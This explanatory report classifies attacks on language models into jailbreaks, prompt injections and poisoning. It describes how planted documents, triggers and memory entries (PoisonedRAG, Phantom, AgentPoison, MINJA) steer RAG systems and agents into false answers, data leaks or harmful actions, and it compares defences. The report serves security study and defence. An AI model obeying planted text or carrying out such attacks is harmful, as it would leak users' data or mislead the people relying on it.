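# Classifying language model attacks that fit more than one of jailbreak, prompt injection and poisoning

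## What jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning attacks are

Large language models are programs that generate text piece by piece. They run inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and inside assistants that read email, search the web and write code. An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a weakness in the model or the software around it. Researchers usually sort these attacks into jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, presents the same three as the major threats to language models.

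A jailbreak gets a model to produce output or take actions that its safety training should prevent. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions of the operator or the user. Poisoning, in the strict sense, means altering a model's training data or weights before the model goes into use. Many published attacks fit two of these descriptions and some fit none, which makes them hard to classify in a survey, a benchmark or an incident report. This difficulty stems from how a model acquires its behaviour and how text gets into it.

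This report refers to four parties. The provider trains and hosts the model. The operator, such as a shop that runs a customer-service bot, builds an application on the model. The user uses that application, and everyone else is a third party. One company can be both provider and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### How training shapes a model

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Training changes these numbers in several stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of those examples, which takes weeks or months. The resulting base model contains a wide range of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

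Post-training comes next, and much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrower dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they don't, often based on human ratings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes instruction and safety fine-tuning as the steps that turn a pretrained model into a helpful and harmless assistant. Safety training teaches the model to refuse, for example, a request for help with a weapon. Because this behaviour is learned and stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, more training can weaken it.

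Outsiders have some influence over both rounds of training. Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes that pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish something that may end up in a future model's training data. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could in principle infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues add that researchers have paid less attention to how practical this is.

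Safety training is only one of several safeguards. Providers and operators also monitor use and add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. The model can still refuse an attack that gets past a filter, and a filter can still block a harmful output that the model produces.

### How text reaches a model

During a conversation the weights normally stay fixed. What steers the reply is the text in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a study that classifies prompt injections, write this context as

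C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user message and *d* a set of data segments. The operator writes the system prompt, which might tell a shop's bot to discuss only the shop's products. The user types the user message. The data segments are whatever the application adds along the way: retrieved documents, tool results, web pages, stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in *s* and *u*, and should treat *d* purely as material to work on.

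Retrieved documents usually reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Prompt injection* (2025), a blog series by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, calls RAG quite a simple trick. The application searches a collection for fragments relevant to the user's question, joins them with the question in a single prompt, and sends that to the model. No training takes place. A company can use RAG to get answers about its own handbook, and an edit to the handbook can change the next answer.

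Tool results reach the model in a similar way. When the model requests an action, such as opening the latest email, the application carries it out and adds the resulting text to the conversation. Memory is text that the application saves in one session and puts back into the context in a later one.

All of this ends up as one sequence of text, so providers try to teach their models whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the model follows the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Hard safety rules have the highest level, and neither operators nor users can override them. Many other rules are defaults that an operator or user may change. Damianakis and Psounis, who compared several vendors' documents, rank the operator's prompt below the provider's and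 the user's message below the operator's. Web pages, tool results and retrieved documents have no authority. The two researchers caution that this ranking summarizes vendors' practice and is not a formal standard.

Models don't always follow the ranking. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work Willison (2026) discusses, found that models rely heavily on a passage's style to identify its source. When the researchers reworded attack text to look less like text from a privileged source, while keeping its meaning, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 61% to 10%. The labels that mark text as trusted or untrusted evidently affect models less than their designers hoped.

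### A clear example of each category

The "grandma exploit" is a well-known jailbreak. A user puts a request for dangerous instructions inside a sentimental family story, and the model, which would refuse the plain request, answers in keeping with the story. Damianakis and Psounis use this example but specify that the model has no system prompt. The operator has then given no instructions for the user to override, so the attack bypasses only the model's safety training.

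The standard example of prompt injection involves an assistant that handles a user's email. A stranger sends the user a message that tells the assistant to find confidential sales figures in the mailbox and forward them to the stranger. If the assistant obeys, the user loses private data without having done anything unusual. Safety training may not prevent this, because searching a mailbox and forwarding messages are the assistant's ordinary work. These actions are wrong here because the stranger has no right to order them.

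This is an indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in content the model reads rather than in the user's message. In a direct injection the user supplies the overriding text, as when someone gets an app to write a poem about pirates even though its developer told it to translate. Indirect injections have long occurred outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement showing that malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

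Souly and colleagues give a clear example of poisoning. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and some variations in the amount of clean data.

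To measure the effect, they compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 ordinary text passages. They used perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly degraded. In the main comparison across the four sizes, models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents showed increases above 200 by the end of training, while 100 documents did not produce a successful backdoor. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks on large models impractical. This result is strong evidence against that assumption for simple backdoors. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for still larger models or for more harmful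 behaviours.

The model's weights in that experiment were damaged before anyone used it. Nobody asked for forbidden content, and there was no operator's instruction to override.

### What separates injection from jailbreaking

Each example shows one feature and lacks the other two. Everyday usage is looser, and people often call any hostile prompt a "prompt injection". Willison tried to correct this in March 2024 with *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison describes jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection, on the same account, attacks an application built on a model by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless it involves "concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings".

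The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A poorly written website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the visitor types something that the database executes as part of the command. The same mistake can happen on a larger scale with language models, because developers write instructions in the same ordinary language that strangers use in emails.

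Willison also thought that jailbreaks and prompt injections carried different risks. The common risk from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot. In theory, a jailbroken model could at worst help someone commit a crime, but Willison knew of no real example. The damage from an injection depends on what the application can access and do, so an assistant that can read private data and send messages is a far more serious target than a translation app. This comparison reflects the models of early 2024, but the definitions do not depend on it.

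Willison proposed keeping jailbreaking and prompt injection separate as concepts, but acknowledged in the same essay that prompt injection can sometimes be used to jailbreak a model, so one attack can involve both. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them.

Some readers came to accept Willison's distinction. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes an online exchange that included Willison as the turning point in its author's understanding of the terms. But there is still no general agreement on them. A few weeks before the March essay, Willison had objected in a note on *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) that NIST, the US standards agency, treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which audits what attack benchmarks cover, confines prompt injection to instructions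 that arrive through external data, such as web pages, files and tool descriptions. This definition excludes a user who overrides an operator's prompt directly, so it would not count the attack on the translation app as a prompt injection, although Willison's test does.

### Why the categories overlap

The disagreement is partly about words, but better wording alone would not remove it, because the three categories are defined by different features of an attack. A jailbreak is defined by the attacker's goal, which is to get past safety training. An injection is defined by the means, which is text that takes over from trusted instructions. Poisoning is defined by what the attacker altered and when. One attack can therefore fit more than one category. For example, an attacker can use injected text to get past safety training, which makes the attack both an injection and a jailbreak.

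Damianakis and Psounis therefore hold that jailbreaks and injections overlap, but that neither category contains the other. Poisoning overlaps with jailbreaking in the same way. Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment in which poisoned training data gave a fine-tuned model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, which is the goal of a jailbreak.

Surveys that each apply one criterion consistently can still disagree about which attacks are jailbreaks. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaks, lists tampering with training data or model parameters among the jailbreak methods. Classifying by goal supports this, because safety training has failed if the altered model now gives forbidden answers. Classifying by what the attacker alters would make the same attacks poisoning. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) instead contrasts jailbreaks with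 training-time poisoning. It explains that jailbreaks exploit the ambiguity between instructions and user-provided data, which others use to identify an injection. The jailbreak chapters of these two surveys therefore cover different sets of attacks.

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) do not treat attack names as mutually exclusive. They find terms such as "poisoning" and "prompt injection" too coarse on their own. "Poisoning" can refer to attacks on pretraining data, a retrieval collection, a tool description or a stored memory, and the text of a "prompt injection" can come directly from the user or through a document, a memory or a tool.

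### What depends on the label

People choose defences according to how an attack is labelled, so a team that mislabels one may reinforce a part of the system that the attacker never touched. Willison warns against buying a "prompt injection" detector that its vendor trained on jailbreaks, because it may catch a jailbreak such as the grandmother story but miss an injected instruction to forward the sales figures, which looks harmless out of context. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang match defences to what the attacker can control. Against a user who can only send prompts, they list refusal training, output filtering and rate limits. Against someone who controls a web page or an email, they list labels that record where text came from, separation of contexts and tight limits on what the assistant may do. Against someone who can reach the training data, they list provenance records, signed datasets and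 scans for poison.

The choice of label also affects what researchers count. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions. In keeping with their definition, they excluded benchmarks of harmful requests with no system instructions to override. The exclusion is defensible, but it means that figures from the collection provide little information about jailbreaks sent to a model without system instructions.

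Responsibility for repairs can also depend on the label. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and it accepts reports of third-party prompt injection in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, and quotes the company as saying that it periodically runs private bounties instead. Someone who reports an attack with features of both has to choose a description before the company has looked at the attack.

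The label "jailbreak" was disputed in June 2026, after the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. In its statement, included in Willison's record of the affair, Anthropic said it understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, said no one had bypassed anything. The model had declined to review insecure code for security problems but had then agreed to repair it, which she regarded as the model working as intended.

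Both sides had the same facts about what the model did but disagreed about what its safety training was meant to prevent. A definition based on the attack's goal cannot classify a case until that disagreement is resolved.

### Three questions in place of one label

The categories rest on separate criteria, so each criterion can be checked separately. The working questions below were written for this report and do not come from any published standard.

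- Does the attack defeat safety training?
- Does untrusted text override trusted instructions?
- Does the attack alter training data or weights?

For consistency, the answers describe how an attack works when it succeeds in a particular system, because the same words can have different effects in different systems. The grandmother story defeats safety training but overrides nobody's instructions when it is sent to a model without a system prompt. If a shop's bot receives the same story, it also overrides the operator's instruction to discuss only the shop's products.

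A user has more authority than a web page but less than the operator, so a user's message counts as untrusted when it works against the operator's prompt. Safety training does not count as an instruction for this purpose. If it did, every jailbreak would also be an injection, and the question about overriding would add no information. Damianakis and Psounis draw the same distinction when they place injection below the top level of authority and reserve the top level for jailbreaks.

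An attack counts as poisoning only if it alters training data or weights. Altering retrieved documents, stored memories or tool descriptions does not count, even if an author calls it "poisoning", because the model reads these texts while in use.

Each answer can be yes or no whatever the other two are, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Defeats safety training? | Untrusted text overrides trusted instructions? | Alters training data or weights? | What belongs here |
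|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Clear jailbreak: the grandmother story, sent to a model with no system prompt |
| No | Yes | No | Clear prompt injection: the email that has sales figures forwarded |
| No | No | Yes | Clear poisoning: the backdoor that produces gibberish |
| Yes | Yes | No | Jailbreak and injection at once |
| Yes | No | Yes | Jailbreak by way of poisoning |
| No | Yes | Yes | Injection and poisoning, with safety training intact |
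| Yes | Yes | Yes | All three features |
| No | No | No | None of the three |

Three rows of the table contain the clear examples. Four other rows contain the overlaps, which a single label would describe incompletely. The table does not predict how common each kind of attack is, and some rows may have almost no real examples.

The row with three noes can still include attacks. Some belong to other branches of security, such as membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a given text was part of the training data. Others are much closer to the three categories. A false document in a RAG collection may contain no instruction, leave the weights unchanged and concern a harmless question, and still cause the model to give the user a wrong answer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count retrieval collections among the things an attacker can poison, so an attack that scores no on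 all three questions can still be called poisoning.

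## Poisoned documents that a model retrieves

A false document can mislead a RAG system without containing any instructions. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then adds a few texts to the collection that the system searches. When a user asks the question, the system gives the attacker's answer. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the chosen answer is Tim Cook of Apple. The same attack could make a chatbot recommend a particular brand or report that a healthy company faces bankruptcy.

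The attacker needs little beyond a way to get text into the collection. If the collection draws on Wikipedia, editing a page may be enough. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An attacker could also post text on a website that the system indexes, or be an employee who can change a company's shared files. The attacker cannot read the rest of the collection or send queries to the model. The researchers tested one attacker who knows the parameters of the retriever, the program that selects documents, and one who doesn't.

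### What a planted text must do

The retriever turns the question and every text in the collection into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. It then scores each text Tᵢ against the question Q:

S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the embeddings, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. If D is the whole collection, the retriever passes on

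E(Q; D) = the k texts in D with the highest scores S(Q, Tᵢ)

and the model writes its answer from the question and these k texts. In the main experiments k was 5. The attack adds a set of planted texts, Γ, so the retriever now chooses from D ∪ Γ, the original collection and the planted texts together.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it scores among the top k texts, because the model receives only those. The generation condition is that the text leads the model to the attacker's chosen answer when it is the only text provided. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that works alone is also more likely to work alongside others.

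Comparison attacks on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, show why both conditions matter. Texts that met only the retrieval condition filled 99% of the available places but produced the chosen answer just 1% of the time. The retriever never selected texts adapted from a jailbreak method that searches for adversarial suffixes, and their success rate was 2%.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

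For the main test, Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer to each, and the researchers checked that it was wrong. They planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. When the model was Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker did not know the retriever's parameters, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Before the attack, it had answered 70% correctly. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on HotpotQA and 91% of the time on MS-MARCO, two other question sets.

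The planted share for a single question is tiny:

5 ÷ 2,681,468 ≈ 0.0000019

The five planted texts for each target question made up about 1.9 per million texts in the collection. Each batch had ten target questions, so the collection held fifty planted texts at a time, or about 19 per million.

The figure is similar only by coincidence to the 0.00016% of training text that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. In training, the poisoned documents are mixed with everything else the model learns from. A retriever discards almost the whole collection before the model reads anything, and here the planted texts made up about 96% of the five that remained. The share of the retrieved texts is therefore a better measure of the danger than the share of the collection. When the researchers raised k to 50, so that only about a tenth of what the model read came from the attacker,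 the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%.

The system retrieved planted texts for 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed. An operator who spot-checked the system would therefore probably not notice the attack.

### Why the attack gets three noes

Zou and colleagues explain why their attack, PoisonedRAG, differs from each of the usual categories. A prompt injection gives the model an instruction, whereas PoisonedRAG's texts supply false information. For comparison, they also tested an injection, a planted text that orders the model to give the chosen answer, and it succeeded on 62% of the Natural Questions targets. A jailbreak aims to get around safety rules, but no such rule forbids naming a company's chief executive. PoisonedRAG is not training-data poisoning either, because it changes neither the model's training data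 nor the retriever's. It can therefore work even when both come from large companies whose training an outsider could hardly tamper with.

For this attack, the answer to all three questions from the previous section is no. The attack does not defeat safety training, because the question is harmless and gives the model no reason to refuse. It does not override a trusted instruction, because the operator told the model to answer from the retrieved texts and the model did. Although the attack has "poisoned" in its name, it does not change any training data or weights.

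"Poisoning" here has a wider meaning that includes tampering with data a system looks things up in, even if no model learns from it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) formally defines "data poisoning in RAG systems" as an attack that adds crafted documents to the knowledge base without changing any parameters of the retriever or the model. Other authors call this corpus poisoning, knowledge poisoning or knowledge corruption, so anyone compiling a survey has to search for all of these terms. NIST classifies PoisonedRAG under indirect prompt injection.

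### Whether every planted text is an injection

NIST's choice can be defended. An outsider's text enters through a document and determines what the system tells the user. The model also reads statements and commands as one sequence of text. The operator presumably wanted correct answers, and the planted text prevents them. On this view, any planted text that controls the answer is an injection, whether it is phrased as a statement or a command.

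But defeating the purpose of an instruction is different from overriding it. Suppose an office clerk gets the same five pages and the same order to answer from them. If one page says to forward the sales figures to a stranger, a competent clerk ignores it. If the pages give the wrong name for a company's chief executive and the clerk has no other information, the clerk will repeat the wrong name without disobeying anyone. The broad definition would also make the attacker's intent the only difference between an injection and an honest mistake on a web page.

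An experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, bears on this dispute. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants just one text per question. The text makes a false claim and gives no explicit command. The researchers compared it with a planted instruction under two defences that other teams had designed against prompt injection. The results on Natural Questions were very different:

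- A language model that screens texts for injected instructions cut the planted instruction's success to 6%. The two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded 94% and 92% of the time.
- A warning in the prompt lowered the planted instruction's success from 78% to 63%. It left one version of CorruptRAG at 94% and moved the other from 93% to 92%.

The screening model caught 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean texts, twice the rate for the CorruptRAG texts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their attack is not a special kind of prompt injection.

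A detector's failure to flag these texts can't determine how injection should be defined, since it shows only that the detector doesn't classify them as commands. It is still good evidence that the distinction matters in practice. An operator who classifies CorruptRAG as injection and buys an injection detector will remain exposed to the attack.

Some planted texts will be hard to classify, such as a document that disputes the others the retriever selects. A claim that the other documents are mistaken is a statement, while an order to ignore them is an instruction, but both may have the same effect on the answer. A classifier therefore has to read the planted text to tell which it is.

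Recent papers disagree about how indirect injection and knowledge poisoning relate. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) treats them as related but distinct attacks, where indirect injection puts instructions into retrieved content and knowledge poisoning puts false evidence there. *RAGSentinel* (2026) discusses instruction-carrying documents under knowledge poisoning, the reverse of NIST's arrangement.

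### Documents that wait for a word

PoisonedRAG needs separate texts for every question. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) instead plants one document that the retriever selects whenever a question contains a particular word or name. The trigger can be the name of a brand or well-known person, which users will type on their own. The retriever should not select the document for questions without the trigger.

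The researchers tried the attack with five aims. The planted document could make the model refuse to answer, express a biased opinion, insult or threaten the user, reveal the passages it had retrieved, or misuse a tool such as email. They tested seven models and thirteen triggers. They also attacked Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions using files on the user's computer, and got it to express biased opinions and leak passages it had retrieved.

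Phantom's document contains a command, not just a false statement, so the attack overrides trusted instructions. When the attacker wants the model to produce threats or insults, the document must also defeat the model's safety training, which makes the attack a jailbreak as well. Chaudhari and colleagues call the scheme "backdoor poisoning" but stress that it doesn't require tampering with training.

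*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to agents, systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools. Many agents keep records of earlier tasks and look up the most similar ones as examples to imitate. The attacker plants a few records that pair a request with a harmful action. If a later request contains the trigger, the retriever picks the planted records and the agent copies the harmful action.

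AgentPoison attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that handles hospital records. The retriever picked the planted records in 82% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. Planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, so a citation of AgentPoison's success rate is ambiguous unless it specifies which figure it uses.

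Whether AgentPoison overrides an instruction depends on what it makes the agent do. If the planted records cause a driving agent to brake at the wrong moment, the agent is still doing its task, but badly. If they cause a hospital agent to delete a patient's data when a doctor asked it to look something up, they have overridden the doctor's instruction.

### False records in an agent's memory

AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write to the store directly and that the trigger appears in the victim's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, consider both assumptions unrealistic. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries and reads the replies. The agent itself writes the harmful records into its memory as it answers. These records can affect other users because the researchers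 assume that all users share one memory bank. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first need to get into the victim's account.

In one MINJA attack on a medical agent, a planted record falsely links one patient's number to another patient's data. When someone later asks for the first patient's prescription, the agent retrieves the second patient's. In tests on agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the harmful records got into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the full attack succeeded 76.8% of the time. The false record leads the agent to the wrong data without cancelling the request, so MINJA gets three noes, like PoisonedRAG. But the attacker's text enters through a user message and harms a different user.

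Other attacks on memory are injections. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read a planted instruction once, in a tool result, and then store it. In their example, an email falsely says that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too. The text comes from a source with no authority, but in a later session it looks like the user's own wish.

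Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna. They added the planted text to one tool result in the first session, then followed the agent through later tasks while the attacker did nothing more. The attacker's instruction affected 8% to 21% of the later tasks, depending on the memory system. In 15% to 46% of the runs, at least one task was affected.

They measured storage, retrieval and action separately. Four of the five systems stored some form of the planted text almost every time. The fifth, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored it in 61% of runs. One system almost always stored the text but retrieved it for only a third of later tasks. In four systems, the attack succeeded in only about a quarter of the tasks for which the agent retrieved the text. Zou and colleagues' two conditions also apply here, but the system must first store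 the text.

The risk was much lower when the memory already held about fifty harmless conversations. The attack then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in one system. Even so, 45% of runs with another system had at least one affected task. The planted text could also spread, because an agent that acted on it sometimes wrote a new memory entry about what it had done. Deleting the original entry would then leave copies behind.

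The three questions sort these attacks as follows.

| Attack | Where the planted text is | Defeats safety training? | Overrides trusted instructions? | Alters training data or weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Document collection | No | No | No |
| CorruptRAG | Document collection | No | No | No |
| Phantom, to cause refusals | Document collection | No | Yes | No |
| Phantom, to cause threats or insults | Document collection | Yes | Yes | No |
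| AgentPoison | Memory or document collection | No | Depends on the action | No |
| MINJA | Shared memory | No | No | No |
| The attack tested by Yang and colleagues | Memory, by way of a tool result | No | Yes | No |

### Whether "backdoor" names a behaviour or a place

Phantom, AgentPoison and MINJA all act like backdoors triggered by a word, phrase or patient number, but they leave the model's weights unchanged.

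Authors differ on whether to call these attacks "backdoors". Chen and colleagues call AgentPoison a backdoor attack and list as one of its advantages that it requires no training. Phantom has circulated under two subtitles, one with "backdoor attacks" and one with "trigger attacks". Dong and colleagues associate conventional backdoors with poisoned training data. They point out that conventional backdoor attacks don't carry over to memory records, because the agent uses those records only as examples while it is working.

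The repair depends on where the backdoor is. A backdoor in the weights is in every copy of the model, and deleting suspicious documents will not remove it. A backdoor in a document collection is part of one operator's system, and the operator can remove it by deleting the planted entry and any copies. Replacing the model may not help, because the new model will search the same collection.

For testing, how a backdoor behaves matters more than where it is hidden. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they will usually miss both kinds of backdoor. Someone who can see only the system's inputs and outputs may be unable to tell where the attacker hid the behaviour.

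If "backdoor" refers to behaviour alone, however, it can cover too much, because every document in a RAG collection, including PoisonedRAG's, lies unused until someone asks a suitable question. *RAG Security and Privacy* has this problem, since it describes ordinary RAG poisoning in terms of "specific trigger queries" and then defines trigger-based poisoning separately. A sensible limit is to call an attack a backdoor only when the attacker has chosen an activating input that is separate from the subject of the planted text. This would include a brand name that makes the model refuse any question containing it, but not a false statement about OpenAI's chief executive that the retriever finds because someone asked about that person. MINJA is a borderline case, since the patient's number is both the trigger and the subject of the false record.

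The term "backdoor" works best as the name of a behaviour, as long as writers also specify whether the backdoor is in the weights, a document collection or memory. The word alone then no longer implies that anyone tampered with training.

### How well the attacks work on newer models

The 97% result comes from a 2023 model and an attacker with five texts per question. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) allowed the attacker only one text and tested eight models on questions that each system answered correctly before the attack. On Natural Questions, a single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 55% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 46% with GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG succeeded 82% and 76% of the time with the same two models. On HotpotQA, CorruptRAG succeeded 91% of the time with GPT-5.5.

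Newer models are not consistently safer. The single PoisonedRAG text had succeeded only 33% of the time on Natural Questions with the older GPT-4o. Average success rates were lower for the study's four stronger models than for its four cheaper ones, but only by 12 points for each attack, at 43% versus 55% for PoisonedRAG and 65% versus 77% for CorruptRAG. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that stronger models check a retrieved claim against what they learned in training. This helps less when the claim is about something that may have changed since training.

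Other work finds that an attack's success depends on the test conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and found them significantly less effective on expanded versions of the usual question sets. More elaborate RAG designs and agents remained vulnerable. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) reports that earlier attacks were less effective against a small model trained to reason step by step, but an attack designed for such models was more effective.

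The scoring method can inflate these figures. Most of these studies count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Zou and colleagues found that this rule worked well for undefended systems with five planted texts. When they read the PaLM 2 replies themselves, they counted 98% as successes, compared with 97% under the rule. The rule worked less well when Dahal and Xiong ran a single PoisonedRAG text against Llama-3-8B on 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model classified only 35 as endorsing it and 9 as unclear.

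The difference grew when they added TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, the same number as without the defence, but the judge found that only 11 of them endorsed it. With TrustRAG, the answer disappeared from 20 replies and appeared in 20 others. When the researchers read those 20 new replies, they found that 14 mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. An attack success rate for a defended RAG system is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

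### Defences that do not look for instructions

CorruptRAG shows that a filter for commands can miss a false statement. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar finding by Giri and colleagues. Their checker reliably blocked injected instructions but had trouble with documents in which someone had swapped one name for another. Defences against retrieval poisoning therefore need to use another signal, such as disagreement between documents, unusual retrieval scores, the model's internal state or a document's origin.

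Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences that don't depend on spotting an instruction. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions with one planted text.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55 | 82 | 92 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 50 | 79 | 98 |
| TrustRAG | Filters passages that conflict with other evidence or the model's own knowledge | 50 | 72 | 76 |
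| RobustRAG | Answers from separate groups of passages, then takes a vote | 21 | 20 | 16 |
| InstructRAG | Tells the model to assess the passages critically | 14 | 20 | 16 |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The three strongest defences work about equally well against false statements and planted instructions, as expected if they don't rely on recognising a command. But results vary by model. With GPT-5-mini, AstuteRAG lowered CorruptRAG's success rate only from 83% to 66%. Dahal and Xiong found that a simple warning about unreliable evidence raised Llama-3-8B's rate of endorsed wrong answers on HotpotQA from 35% to 61%.

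AstuteRAG and TrustRAG also use information the model learned in training. The test questions are about public facts, many of which appear in training data. A company's returns policy may not be in that data, in which case the model has nothing to compare a false document with.

A low attack success rate does not prove that a defence is useful, either. A refusal usually counts as a failed attack, so a system that refuses most questions will look secure. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* notes that none of the papers it reviews reports how often the defended system refused. Dahal and Xiong tried to check whether TrustRAG preserved correct answers without an attack, but their judge could not decide for 147 of 200 HotpotQA replies.

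Retrieval filtering is meant to catch a planted text before the model reads it. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores of the retrieved passages. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, two of these detectors stopped 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question, they stopped none of 96 such replies, probably because five texts fill every retrieved slot, leaving no ordinary passages to stand out from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, instead gave the model more correct material to read. This cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

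*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers by examining the model rather than the documents. It records activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes text, just before the answer begins. A separate classifier compares them with labelled examples from correct and poisoned answers. The method caught about 98% of poisoned answers, with a false alarm rate mostly near 1% and at worst 7.5%. It worked whether one text or five had been planted, so it does not share the weakness of the score-based detectors.

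These are strong results, but they come from older open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the activations. A provider has this access, but an operator who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't. The classifier also learned to separate poisoned answers from correct ones, so it may not distinguish a planted falsehood from an accidental error in the same handbook.

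Some defences are designed to work even when the retriever returns planted texts. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) tries to neutralise these texts by controlling how information flows through the system. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) restricts attention, the mechanism by which a model relates parts of its context to one another. With Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, this lowered attack success on Natural Questions from 39% to 18%, and accuracy rose from 42% to 44%.

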